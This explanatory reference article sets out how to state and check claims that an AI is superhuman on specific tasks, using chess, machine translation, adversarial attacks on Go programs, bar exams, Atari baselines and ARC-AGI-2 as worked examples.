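# Defining superhuman AI capability on specified tasks without assuming general superintelligence

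## What it means to say an AI is better than humans at something

A superhuman capability is performance above that of a stated group of people on a stated kind of task. A claim of superhuman capability covers one dimension of performance, or *axis*, at a time, such as winning at chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. A system can outperform every human on one axis and do worse than most children on another, so the claim is much weaker than a claim of general superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks.

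Chess was the first famous case. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of the project, gives the score as 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Kasparov was in good form. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, puts his rating beforehand at 2820, his highest up to then. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second on 32 processors, but it could not play any other game, even draughts.

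### Models, systems and what they can do

People often say "the AI" without specifying whether they mean a model or a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. The components that matter most for measuring performance are the tools the model can use, the amount of computation it is allowed, and the scaffold, which is extra software that helps the model carry out a task.

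An AI system can be much stronger than the language model inside it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, which three Princeton researchers released in October 2026. Queen joins a small language model to a board-reading network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that chooses chess moves. Queen is rated 2697 on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale of chess. Without the Leela network, the language model is rated 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. So "grandmaster strength" fairly describes the whole system but not the language model, which is rated more than 2,000 points lower.

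The same model can score very differently depending on its scaffold, the software built around it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results with different scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. The model solved around 33 percent of the problems with a simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public scaffold known to use it. Top scaffolds of that period typically gave a model more tools or more computing time, and often built in prior knowledge of the test.

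SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, which is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. "Task" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. In chess, the input is a position and the output is a legal move.

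A system's capability is what it can do, which observers have to infer from its performance, or what they have seen it do. Deep Blue's performance was three and a half points from six games against one opponent. Its scores over hundreds of games against many opponents would have shown its capability, but IBM retired the machine after the match, so nobody collected that evidence. Harding and Sharadin, whose definition *Just aware enough* (2026) uses, say that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A lucky success is therefore not enough to show a capability, and a model can have one despite failing under bad conditions.

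*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. Any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark can also be optimised for, so a system can score well without acquiring the underlying ability. A low score may also result from an incidental failure in the test environment. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, traces many such problems to a habit of treating scores as measurements of capability without defining "capability" for the test in question.

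### How well, and over how wide a range

The question "How good is this AI system?" covers both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The best-known attempt to separate the two is a grid in "Levels of AGI", a 2024 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper first appeared in 2023 and was most recently revised in September 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks. The grid's rows grade performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

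| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
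| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | above 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

Level 0, below these, covers tools that involve no AI, such as calculators. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the middle rows harder to reach than they look. A general system gets the level it reaches on *most* tasks, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other things, so they are in the Emerging row. The general column still describes models from that year and doesn't show how current ones would rate.

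AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is in the "superhuman narrow" cell because it does that single task better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues give no separate argument for Stockfish, a chess engine, but it also fits because it plays chess better than any person and does little else. They grade what a system achieves regardless of how it does so, which means brute-force search counts for as much as insight would.

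Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, is one row lower. Morris and colleagues do not explain why, and they call their placements approximate. The lower grade would be reasonable because "outperforms 100% of humans" is a claim about capability, and a one-point win in a single match is a small sample of performance.

The columns are cruder than the rows. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI agents, relays Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the grid makes generality binary. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, shares a cell with Stockfish, which plays only chess and its variants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. The criticism seems right, though it matters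 less for claims about a single axis, because those claims must specify the range of tasks anyway.

The top row also gives only one definition of "superhuman", which requires an AI to outperform all humans but sets no minimum margin. From here on, "superhuman" means better than the people specified in the claim. How much better is a separate matter, which other scales grade more finely, up to optimal play.

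### The five parts of a complete claim

A cell in the grid records the outcome of a comparison, and somebody still has to fix the terms of that comparison. Morris and colleagues leave several of them open, among them which tasks to include and whether the humans may use tools. A claim that others can check needs five parts:

1. The system: the model and its version, with its tools, settings and computing budget.
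2. The axis and task class: the dimension of performance, and the set of tasks that count, with the rules for choosing and scoring them.
3. The human comparator and its conditions: which people, with how much time and preparation, and with what aids.
4. The measure and margin: the unit of comparison, how far above the humans the system comes, and how uncertain that figure is.
5. The status and date: whether the capability is a forecast, a result shown under test, reliable, or in use, and as of when.

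This list was compiled for this reference, but much of it has precedents. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to identify the system, its tools, inference budget and hardware, and to specify the task, metric and any baselines. Their baselines don't have to be human, but a claim of superhuman performance depends on which people the system was compared with.

"AI is superhuman at chess" has none of the five parts in usable form. A complete version might read:

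> As of December 2026, Stockfish 19 running on an ordinary laptop reliably outscores any human player, including the highest-rated, in matches of standard chess. This applies to games at tournament time controls in which the human plays without an engine. No recent match has measured the margin.

The evidence that chess engines play better than any human is strong, though a little indirect. Stockfish's developers state that version 18 is stronger than any human, even on older or low-end hardware, and they report a further gain of up to 44 Elo points for version 19. They are not neutral, but game results support their claim. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005, and in 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

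Now change the system. In July 2025 Magnus Carlsen, whose rating is 2839, played ChatGPT while travelling. El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026) describes the result: Carlsen won without losing a single piece, and ChatGPT lost all its pawns. ChatGPT was "AI" as much as Stockfish was. Queen is a subtler case. On the Elo scale, a player who stands *d* points above an opponent can expect to score this share of the points:

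$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

By this standard, a component can be superhuman even when the system that contains it is not. Queen is rated 142 points below Carlsen, which predicts a score of about 31 percent against him. Novaknown lists the engine network inside Queen at 2987, which predicts a score of about 70 percent. These figures are approximate because ratings earned against different opponents are only roughly comparable.

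The task class matters just as much, even within chess. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5 to 3, but most of the games were fast, and Anand led 1.5 to 0.5 in the two games played at normal tournament pace. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5 to 1 when the engine started each game a knight down. On a related task, such as explaining a position to a beginner in words, Stockfish can't be compared with humans at all, because it produces only moves and evaluations.

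The world chess champion was a safe choice of human comparator in 1997, when Kasparov held the title and had a record rating, but a poor one in July 2026. Kommersant's *Чемпион по провалам* (2026) reports that the reigning champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, had barely kept his rating above 2700 and was about to drop out of the top thirty. Carlsen, who was rated far higher, had declined to defend the classical title. A system rated 2750 would have been superhuman relative to the champion but well short of the best player. The comparison should also specify the human's playing conditions. In 1997 Kasparov complained that he had no access to Deep Blue's recent games. Vladimir Kramnik, who drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, had a copy to practise against for months and could consult it overnight when a long game was adjourned.

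The rewritten claim requires only a small margin, more than half the points. Deep Blue met that requirement in 1997 with 58 percent of the points against Kasparov. That score corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, but six games are far too few to rule out that Kasparov was the stronger player. If the claim had required 90 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, Deep Blue would have fallen well short.

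Changing only the date or status (forecast, demonstrated or deployed) in a true claim can make it false. An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won a match against him fifteen months later, and that single demonstration was the highest status it reached. Morris and colleagues require only a demonstration for a place in their grid, so a reader cannot tell from the cell alone whether anyone relies on the system. A forecast has a weaker status than a demonstration but can be just as precise. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, which specified the human, the game and the deadline. He won the bet in 1978, then lost 4–0 to the program Deep Thought in December 1989.

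## Which tasks the claim covers

An AI can translate single sentences as well as a professional and still do worse than one on whole articles. A claim that it "translates as well as people" is therefore incomplete without a *task class*, the set of tasks that count, with rules for what belongs in the set, how to sample from it, how much weight each kind of task gets, and how to score the results.

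### What a task class consists of

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year, and its organisers have to settle all four rules. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did so for 2025. They included news, fiction, speech and social media posts, among other domains, and accepted only texts that originated in the source language. For sampling, they used a program to estimate how hard each document was to translate, and kept the hardest news, speech and social media documents. They weighted the domains about equally by aiming for around 9,000 words from each. For most languages, professional annotators then marked the errors in each passage and scored it.

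Other choices would have been just as reasonable. A firm that translates product manuals would want manuals in the sample and would probably prefer typical documents to hard ones.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, provides a compact notation for all this. A task is a set of instances μ, such as individual mazes of different sizes and layouts, with a distribution *p* that gives the chance of drawing each one. *R*(π, μ) is the numerical result that system π gets on instance μ, and its average over repeated tries is the system's performance on that instance. If a task class contains several kinds of task, numbered *k* = 1, 2 and so on, each with its own distribution and a weight *w*, the overall score is

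$$S(\pi) = \sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p_k}\left[R(\pi,\mu)\right], \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The AI is superhuman on the class if its *S* is higher than that of the people in the claim.

A benchmark is a sample from a task class and may represent that class poorly. WMT's 2025 test of literary translation from English consisted of the first two chapters of one amateur story from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. If a system translated those chapters better than a professional, that would be weak evidence that it could do the same with novels.

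The weights alone can decide who wins. Suppose an AI scores 95 on short tasks and 50 on long ones, while humans score 80 and 75. If short tasks get 80% of the weight, the AI leads by 86 to 79:

$$0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 = 86 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 75 = 79$$

If only the weights change and long tasks get 80%, the AI trails the humans 59 to 76. With equal weights, it trails 72.5 to 77.5. The two sides tie when short tasks get 62.5% of the weight, and the AI leads only above that.

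Reporting only "86 against 79" leaves out the choice of weights that produced the lead. Reporting the scores for short and long tasks separately lets readers apply their own weights. They can also see when the weights don't matter, because an AI that beats people on both kinds of task will be ahead under any weighting.

Burden would go further and report capabilities instead of test scores. For mazes, that could mean reporting the largest maze the system reliably solves, which wouldn't change if the test-setter added a hundred easy mazes. In the example, it would mean reporting the task length at which the AI stops outperforming people. Such a measure is more informative than a percentage but harder to get, because the evaluator needs to know what makes a task difficult for the system.

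### Three ways to choose the axes

The axes are also a choice, and in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) traces some well-known disagreements about AI to that choice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers today's language models intelligent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that AI systems aren't even as smart as a house cat. According to Nguyen, Hinton is judging behaviour and LeCun is judging reasoning, but both call what they are judging "intelligence".

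*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of axes for measuring jaggedness, which is how uneven an AI's strengths and weaknesses are compared with the human pattern. The sources are theories of human cognition, lists of practical skills, and data on what people use AI for. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, also led the "Levels of AGI" paper.

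Cognitive theories supply axes such as reasoning and memory. The leading theories have about ten to twenty top-level categories, few enough to survey easily, and the categories come from research rather than a company's product plans. But a list of human abilities can miss things that AI does and people don't. It is also unclear whether an AI that scores high on a memory test, for example, will be useful for real work.

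Scores on practical skills, such as coding and writing, are easier to interpret. A company can tell from a coding score whether a model might suit its programmers, and many existing benchmarks already measure such skills. But O*NET, the American database of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart, ESCO, lists about 14,000 skills. Any list short enough to use leaves most of them out, and it is hard to justify the selection on principle. Skills also differ between cultures and change as jobs change.

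Data on deployed AI shows which tasks people and businesses give it. Policymakers may care most about this, but the data always lags behind events, and a task's economic value varies with time and place.

Practical skills usually seem the best choice for a claim about one axis, because a reader can picture what "better than radiologists at finding tumours on scans" would mean. Cognitive abilities suit claims about breadth. Usage data may be most useful for weighting tasks. If 80% of requests to an AI are for short tasks, that is a good reason to give short tasks 80% of the weight. This weighting still slightly favours the AI, though, because people tend to bring it tasks it already does well.

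### A score with a cap on each domain

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to use cognitive axes. It defines AGI as AI that can do as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult, at least as well. Its axes are ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of studies of how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score" out of 100.

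| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

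Each domain has its own internal weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each.

The cap stops a system from making up for a weakness with an extraordinary strength. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from experience. The score is therefore a reasonable test of breadth, but it can't support a claim of superhuman performance on anything, because a system that just meets the standard in mathematics gets the same 10 points as one that is better than every living mathematician.

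The total is also sensitive to the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and accept that others could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 97% if only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, and 40% on the other seven domains together. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile, and note that a system could reach 90% overall while having a form of amnesia. Newer models have since replaced both models in the table, so these scores illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the current state of AI.

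The framework also keeps the task class separate from any benchmark. It specifies tasks, gives examples, and leaves evaluators to test them with the best methods available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. This makes the score harder to game than one based on a fixed set of questions, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

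### "Human parity" in translation

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations of a test set. They did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

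Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 for how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Microsoft's top system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0, and a new human translation that Microsoft commissioned averaged 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. The difference was not significant. Combo-6 scored significantly higher than WMT's published human translation of the test set, which averaged 62.1 and contained known errors.

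A few months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared Combo-6 with the same commissioned translation using a different method. Professional translators saw the human and machine versions of a text together and chose the better one or called a tie. The text was either a single sentence or a whole article, which averaged about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, or how well the English conveyed the source's meaning. Four others saw only the English and judged fluency. The table gives the share of ratings that favoured the human version, leaving out ties.

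| Judged on | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Fluency | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Ratings of single sentences again showed no significant difference in adequacy. The other three results all significantly favoured the human translator. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human consistently called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while Combo-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Combo-6 translated each sentence separately, so nothing kept its terms consistent. Raters who see only a single sentence can miss this kind of error.

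In Läubli and colleagues' experiment, human translations did better on fluency even for single sentences. Hassan and colleagues' 2018 claim of parity therefore depended on asking only about meaning, as well as on the length of the text. Läubli and colleagues had few raters, who often disagreed, so their experiment doesn't precisely measure how much better the human translations were, but it is still good evidence against a general claim of parity.

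Machine translation has improved a great deal since then. In WMT's 2025 comparison, annotators rated at least one system significantly higher than the human translation in nine of 15 language pairs. The human translation was in the top group for the other six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 pairs. The organisers supplied whole documents this time, so AI may appear to have passed the test it failed in 2018.

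In the method that WMT used for most languages, annotators see the whole document but score it one passage at a time, and the document's score is the average. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether these scores reflect how well a document holds together. They made deliberately inconsistent documents by combining passages from several Korean translations of the same English texts, taken from the 2025 comparison. Ten professional translators then scored coherent documents, mixed documents and isolated passages, making 18,420 judgements.

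The mixed documents averaged 86.9 and the coherent ones 86.1, although the mixed ones should have scored lower. The difference was well within the three points the researchers had set as the limit for equivalence. The scoring method gave annotators no way to record the mixing, though it was easy enough to notice. When Kim and colleagues showed three raters a coherent and a mixed version of the same passages and asked which read like the work of a single translator, the raters chose the coherent one in 87.3% of trials.

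This experiment covered one language pair, but the flaw is in the method, so it probably affects other pairs too. If so, the 2025 results support the claim that AI is superhuman in nine language pairs when annotators score each passage and the comparison is with the translators who supplied the reference versions. The results don't show whether AI also produces better translations of whole documents. Läubli and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by asking raters to choose between complete documents. Repeating their experiment with current systems would be more informative than collecting more passage scores.

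### Go programs and the worst case

The Microsoft test left out long texts. Tests of Go programs left out opponents who play strangely on purpose.

KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, and with enough search it was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs purely to beat it. Strong Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but these adversaries learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones. They could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but in the games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

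The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with search turned off, when KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result.

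Next they trained a new adversary against the defended version, and it found a completely different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

- With no search, the defended KataGo lost all 1,048 games.
- With 4,096 search steps per move, already well above the best humans, the defended KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games.
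- With ten million search steps per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games.

These adversaries beat a program that beats professionals, but they are terrible at Go and lose to amateurs. Rating scales such as Elo assume that such circular results don't happen. On the Elo scale, a player who scores 72% against an opponent should be about 164 points stronger, which would make an adversary with that score against the program one of the best Go players in the world.

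KataGo is clearly superhuman on average against people who play normal Go. This is an average-case claim, which concerns the expected result over a stated distribution of opponents, so a few bad losses barely affect it. A worst-case claim concerns the lowest result against any opponent in the class, and a single reliable way of beating the program refutes it. KataGo fails the worst-case claim despite its high average performance. Wang and colleagues also report that human experts learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman Go programs consistently. A claim that KataGo "beats any human" therefore has to specify whether the human knows the strategy.

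The problem was hard to fix. The defence against early passing stopped the attack it was designed for, but not the next one. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games against the adversary. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the adversary. These results don't show whether AI in other fields has similar weaknesses, but it would be surprising if Go were unusual, since the researchers picked KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit.

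KataGo played as a frozen program, and the adversary had an enormous number of games in which to search for a weakness. No human champion has had to face that, and a human who lost a ring of stones twice would probably watch for it in the third game. The comparison was arguably unfair to KataGo, but that doesn't matter much to someone relying on the system. If other people stand to gain from an AI's mistakes, as they do when it screens for fraud, they can run the same kind of search. A claim about such a system should cover its worst-case performance, while average performance is usually enough for a system that nobody has a reason to attack.

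### Bar exams and legal practice

Suppose an AI scores higher than 95% of candidates on a bar exam, the test that law graduates in most American states have to pass before they can practise. The score supports the claim that the AI outperforms most candidates on bar exam questions. The claim that it outperforms most new lawyers at legal work also assumes that the exam measures the ability to do that work.

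A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A bar exam has some construct validity for humans, but it leaves out much of a lawyer's job. The exam questions provide the relevant facts, whereas a lawyer often has to get them from a client who has forgotten some and is reluctant to mention others. Lawyers also negotiate, decide which problems are worth pursuing, and keep track of a case for months.

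Licensing bodies can accept these gaps in their exams because they know other things about the candidates. A person who can explain the rules of evidence has usually spent years studying law, and can be expected to remember on Friday what a client said on Monday. An AI might know more law than anyone alive and still be unable to remember that conversation. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, and if they don't, passing the exam is much weaker evidence of what else the machine can do.

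Burden distinguishes two ways a test result can fail to carry over. The test may not suit a new kind of test-taker. A dog, for example, would get zero on a written intelligence test, mostly because it can't read. Or the test may not suit a new situation, as when success in an exam doesn't lead to success in an office. The bar exam could have both problems when an AI takes it.

Burden treats prediction as the main purpose of evaluation. To test whether exam scores predict how well AI systems do legal work, researchers could give several systems and a group of practising lawyers the same real case files, and have experienced lawyers grade the work without knowing who did it. If the systems with higher exam scores also did better on the files, the exam would be a useful guide to legal work by AI. Otherwise, the exam result would still be true but would matter little to clients.

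The same doubt applies to the ten cognitive domains. Psychologists have spent decades checking that their tests work on people, but that doesn't show that an adapted version measures the same thing in a language model. The translation scores that Kim and colleagues examined are an even clearer case. They were supposed to reflect the quality of a document, but they didn't change when somebody scrambled it.

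### Who chooses the tasks

A company that claims a superhuman result has often also chosen the tasks. In the earlier example, its marketing department would give short tasks 80% of the weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) raises this objection to claims that AGI has arrived because AI outperforms educated adults on many cognitive tasks. The people making the claim can pick the tasks after they have seen what the system can do, and can add or drop tasks later. A system may then look general only because of how they chose the tasks.

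The natural reply is to use a task class that other people fixed in advance. Aguilera Briones treats "in advance" and "other people" as separate requirements, which seems right. To score well on generality, a definition must either set out its range of domains before anyone sees the results or require systems to cope with conditions they were not prepared for. Any later change to the domains must be declared. Who wrote the definition doesn't affect this score, because a company may commit to a broad and demanding set of tasks, and an outside body may choose a narrow or arbitrary one. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise it.

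By these standards, "better than people at many tasks" gets a low grade for generality. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets a high grade because its ten domains come from a theory that predates the argument about AGI, though they still had to decide how to weight the domains and adapt the tests for machines. Aguilera Briones assigned all these grades alone and calls for independent evaluators to repeat the grading. The distinction between timing and authorship is useful even if their grades differ from his.

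Fixing the tasks in advance prevents cherry-picking, but once a task class is public, developers can train for it. WMT reduces this problem by collecting recent texts for each year's test, which changes the sample but keeps the task class roughly the same.

A bigger limitation is that outsiders can choose the wrong tasks too. In 2018, Microsoft used WMT's test set and closely followed established methods for rating translations. One member of the team had helped to organise WMT's evaluations, but the paper disclosed this and stated that he took no part in building the system. Läubli and colleagues praised how carefully the evaluation was done. But the whole field was in the habit of judging sentences one at a time, so using a test from outside Microsoft did not correct that problem.

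A narrower claim would have avoided the dispute, such as "On single sentences from Chinese news, raters found no significant difference in accuracy of meaning between our system and a professional translation." That was true in March 2018, and Läubli and colleagues got the same result with different raters and a different method.

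## Which humans the AI is compared with

Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity compared its system with professional translators. Against language students the same system would probably have won easily, and against the best translators in the field it would probably have lost. The verdict therefore depends on the human comparator, and evaluators mostly choose one of these:

| Human comparator | What the AI has to beat |
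|---|---|
| Typical adults | The average or median score of the general public |
| Skilled adults | The average or median score of people with relevant training or practice |
| The best individual | A champion, a world record, or the top scorer in a sample |
| A pooled group | An answer that several people produce together, for example by voting |
| A whole profession | The work of everyone who does the task for a living, including the specialists who take the hard cases |

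The table is not strictly ordered by difficulty, because five typical adults who vote can outscore one skilled adult, and the top scorer in a small sample may be fairly ordinary.

### Atari beginners and record holders

AI researchers have long used old Atari video games to test programs that learn by trial and error. They usually report a human-normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{a - r}{h - r}$$

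Here *a* is the program's points, *r* is what random play earns, and *h* is what a human earns. A program that plays at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human gets 100%.

The result depends heavily on who supplies *h*. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists scores for a program called Dreamer. In the game Alien, random play earns 228 points, the usual human baseline is 7,128, and the world record is 251,916. Dreamer scored 10,977, which is 156% of human performance if *h* is the baseline but only 4% if *h* is the world record.

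Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that the usual human baseline was a beginner's and that claims of superhuman play based on it were misleading. With that baseline set at 100%, Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median score of about 200%, but the median world record across 58 games was about 4,400%. On a scale from random play (0%) to the world record (100%), Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Earlier tests had also stopped each game after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. Under stricter test rules, an improved version of Rainbow beat one record with the time limit and four without it. Removing the limit raised its mean score from 20% to 31%, but its median only from 2.8% to 3.1%.

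Programs have since become much better at Atari games. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan, Zhuang and colleagues reported a program that broke 24 world records. They also argued that the usual baseline greatly underestimates what humans can do.

World records aren't always a better comparison. A record holder may have spent years on a single game, and few practical questions depend on whether an AI can beat such a person. The beginner's score was a reasonable first target, but "superhuman" suggested a much stronger result than "better than a beginner at all 57 games", which would have been accurate.

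### The best person tested

Many claims compare an AI with the best person in a sample, often in the form "it outperformed everyone we tested". Such a result is more impressive when the evaluators tested more people.

Suppose people's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If evaluators test *n* people drawn at random, the expected top score, in standard deviations above the average, is

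$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the curve at *x* and Φ is the share of people who score below *x*. The next table applies this to a test with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The last column imagines an AI that scores 80.

| People tested | Expected top score, in standard deviations above average | Expected top score, in points | Chance that the AI beats everyone |
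|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 75 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 92 | almost zero |

The AI is the same in every row, but its developers could probably announce that it beat all the participants if there were ten, and almost certainly couldn't if there were a thousand. The top score also varies by chance. In samples of ten it has a standard deviation of nearly six points, so another ten people could easily have a very different top score. The Atari records suggest that real skills may be even more spread out at the top than a bell curve implies.

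The Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) considers requiring a system to match the top scorer in the human sample. It notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and its most demanding profile uses the 99th percentile instead.

Some current human samples are very small. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task. On average, the better of two randomly chosen people is only about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The AI agent still did worse than the better human attempt on most tasks, but these people had an AI coding assistant, so their results are not a baseline for unaided humans. Two attempts can support little more than the paper's own description of each one as a point of comparison, not an ideal solution.

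If the claim is about the best human alive, evaluators should seek out that person rather than rely on a sample to include them. This is easy in chess, which has ratings and public game records. Most kinds of work have no comparable records, so it is safer to compare the AI with a stated point in the distribution of human performance.

### Pooled answers

Groups can do much better than their members. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

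$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

An AI that is right 90% of the time is therefore better than each of the five but worse than their majority vote.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people tend to fall for the same trick questions. Suppose all five people get the same 10% of questions wrong and make independent errors on the rest, with each person still scoring 80% overall. The majority is then right about 89% of the time, and the AI is narrowly ahead. If evaluators publish each person's answers, readers can see how much the voting helped.

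A more generous way of pooling counts a task as solved if anybody, or any two people, solved it. The best-known case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people from varied professional backgrounds on candidate puzzles, paying each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every puzzle solved. They then kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so by this measure humans could solve 100% of the final set. Individual attempts succeeded on 66% of the test items.

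*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the public leaderboard for listing the human score as 100%. The post estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the 120 puzzles used to score AI systems for that leaderboard. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, far above that estimate but below the pooled group's 100%.

The post is right that "100%" is a poor estimate of human performance. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten people will. The 100% figure does show that the puzzles are within reach of people without special training, which is what Chollet and colleagues wanted to establish. Participants might have solved more than 53% with a different incentive. They earned money for each solution within a fixed time, so the sensible strategy was to skip hard puzzles.

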